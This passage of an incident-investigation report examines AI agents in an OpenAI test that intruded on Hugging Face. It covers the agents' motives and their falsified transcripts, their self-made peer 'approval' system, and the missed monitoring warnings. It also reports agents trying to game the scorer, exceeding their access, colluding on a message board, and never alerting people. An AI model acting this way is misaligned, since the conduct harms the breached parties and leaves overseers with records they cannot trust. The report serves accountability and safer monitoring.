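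### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test that selection, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

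OpenAI then supplied a larger set, which it had chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators, using a method auditors would call tracing, found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and identified the likely author of six more.

The investigators learned only from the fuller set of transcripts that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which showed one command when a different one had run. They found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, all of them small tests. They couldn't rule out subtler falsification that left no sign.

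OpenAI concludes in its report that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both findings can be right only if those transcripts were not the logs OpenAI was referring to.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from clock readings the agents had seen, for instance in the output of a command. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test mostly covered stretches with many clock readings, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy at the start and end of a transcript. A timestamp on each entry would have made the estimates unnecessary.

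### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Their evidence came from the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face didn't have. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had already worked out the expected answers by other means. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, including a stolen one. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents were acting on a false belief that a log of their actions alone wouldn't have revealed.

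The investigators also had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most agents received both labels. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning can omit what actually drove its actions.

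### What the investigators couldn't establish

Nobody could rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also removed one of the investigation's best tools. A company that withdraws a faulty AI approver faces the same conflict, and should rerun the system in isolation before deleting anything.

The investigators also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which it expected to take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. It also excluded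 the period after 13 July, when the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates air accidents.

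### Permission from other agents

The agents had developed their own approval system on the message board, using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "GO". Once, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Another time, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

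None of the agents in these two exchanges had authority to give permission, and the second "approval" was only silence, but in a log both exchanges look like an approval process. During the investigation, an analysis model played down one agent's malicious code submission, partly because the other agents had "approved" it. An approval record therefore needs a field for the source of the authority, and the harness shouldn't log the absence of an objection as consent.

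### Warnings that didn't lead to action

OpenAI's monitoring had picked up signs of trouble long before the break-in, which began on 11 July.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | Response | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | 14 |
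| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights on the server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July | 6 |

The first message on the board dates from 12 May, so it was in OpenAI's own storage for two weeks before anyone is known to have seen such activity. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

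This delay was only partly due to people not reading the logs. On 27 June people read the evidence, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what the message board meant.

OpenAI has since set a rule for the monitors that read its models' reasoning. If the staff who receive a serious alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate after studying the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in the next one.

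Hugging Face first noticed the attack, which started on a Saturday, through AI-assisted detection. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

None of the agents alerted a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had considered it.

The payments company could most easily check its logs with a program that runs every evening and lists approvals where the account is new and the phone-call field is "None". A person could then read the few approvals on the list. The Harlow Castings payment would have appeared there the same day, when the bank might still have been able to recall the money.

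### Software that looks for the fault

A long log tempts an investigator to ask a model where things went wrong. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. For each failure, a model had to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They compared three methods:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names both.
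- The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step is left.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and only 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the step.

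A mistaken step is hard to find in a log because small error rates compound. In a 64-step log, repeatedly choosing which half contains the mistake takes six correct decisions in a row, so a model that is right 90% of the time at each one succeeds in about 53% of cases. A model that reads the log step by step and wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps has a 45% chance of reaching a mistake at step 40 without stopping too early.

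The models in that study are now well behind the best ones, so its percentages are a poor guide to current accuracy. The newer models in Dai and colleagues' tests usually identified the cause of a failure, but only in short coding runs with a single agent.

The benchmark's definition of blame also fits approvals poorly. Under it, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the payment log, the agent's proposal comes before the approver's verdict, so the payments agent would get the blame. But the company installed the approver to catch that kind of proposal, so it needs to know that both steps failed.

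The Hugging Face investigation shows how newer models handle a much larger log, though nobody scored it as a benchmark. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in model use. The model was good at well-defined searches, such as finding the author of a message. On open-ended questions it made errors that the researchers missed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception didn't detect the falsified commands. A later search found them in 96 transcripts but missed those falsified by the agent that had started the message board.

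About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The researchers noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A company that asks its approver's own model to investigate a wrong approval takes the same risk. It can reduce the risk by using another developer's model and checking that model's quotations against the log, as with the approver's own findings.
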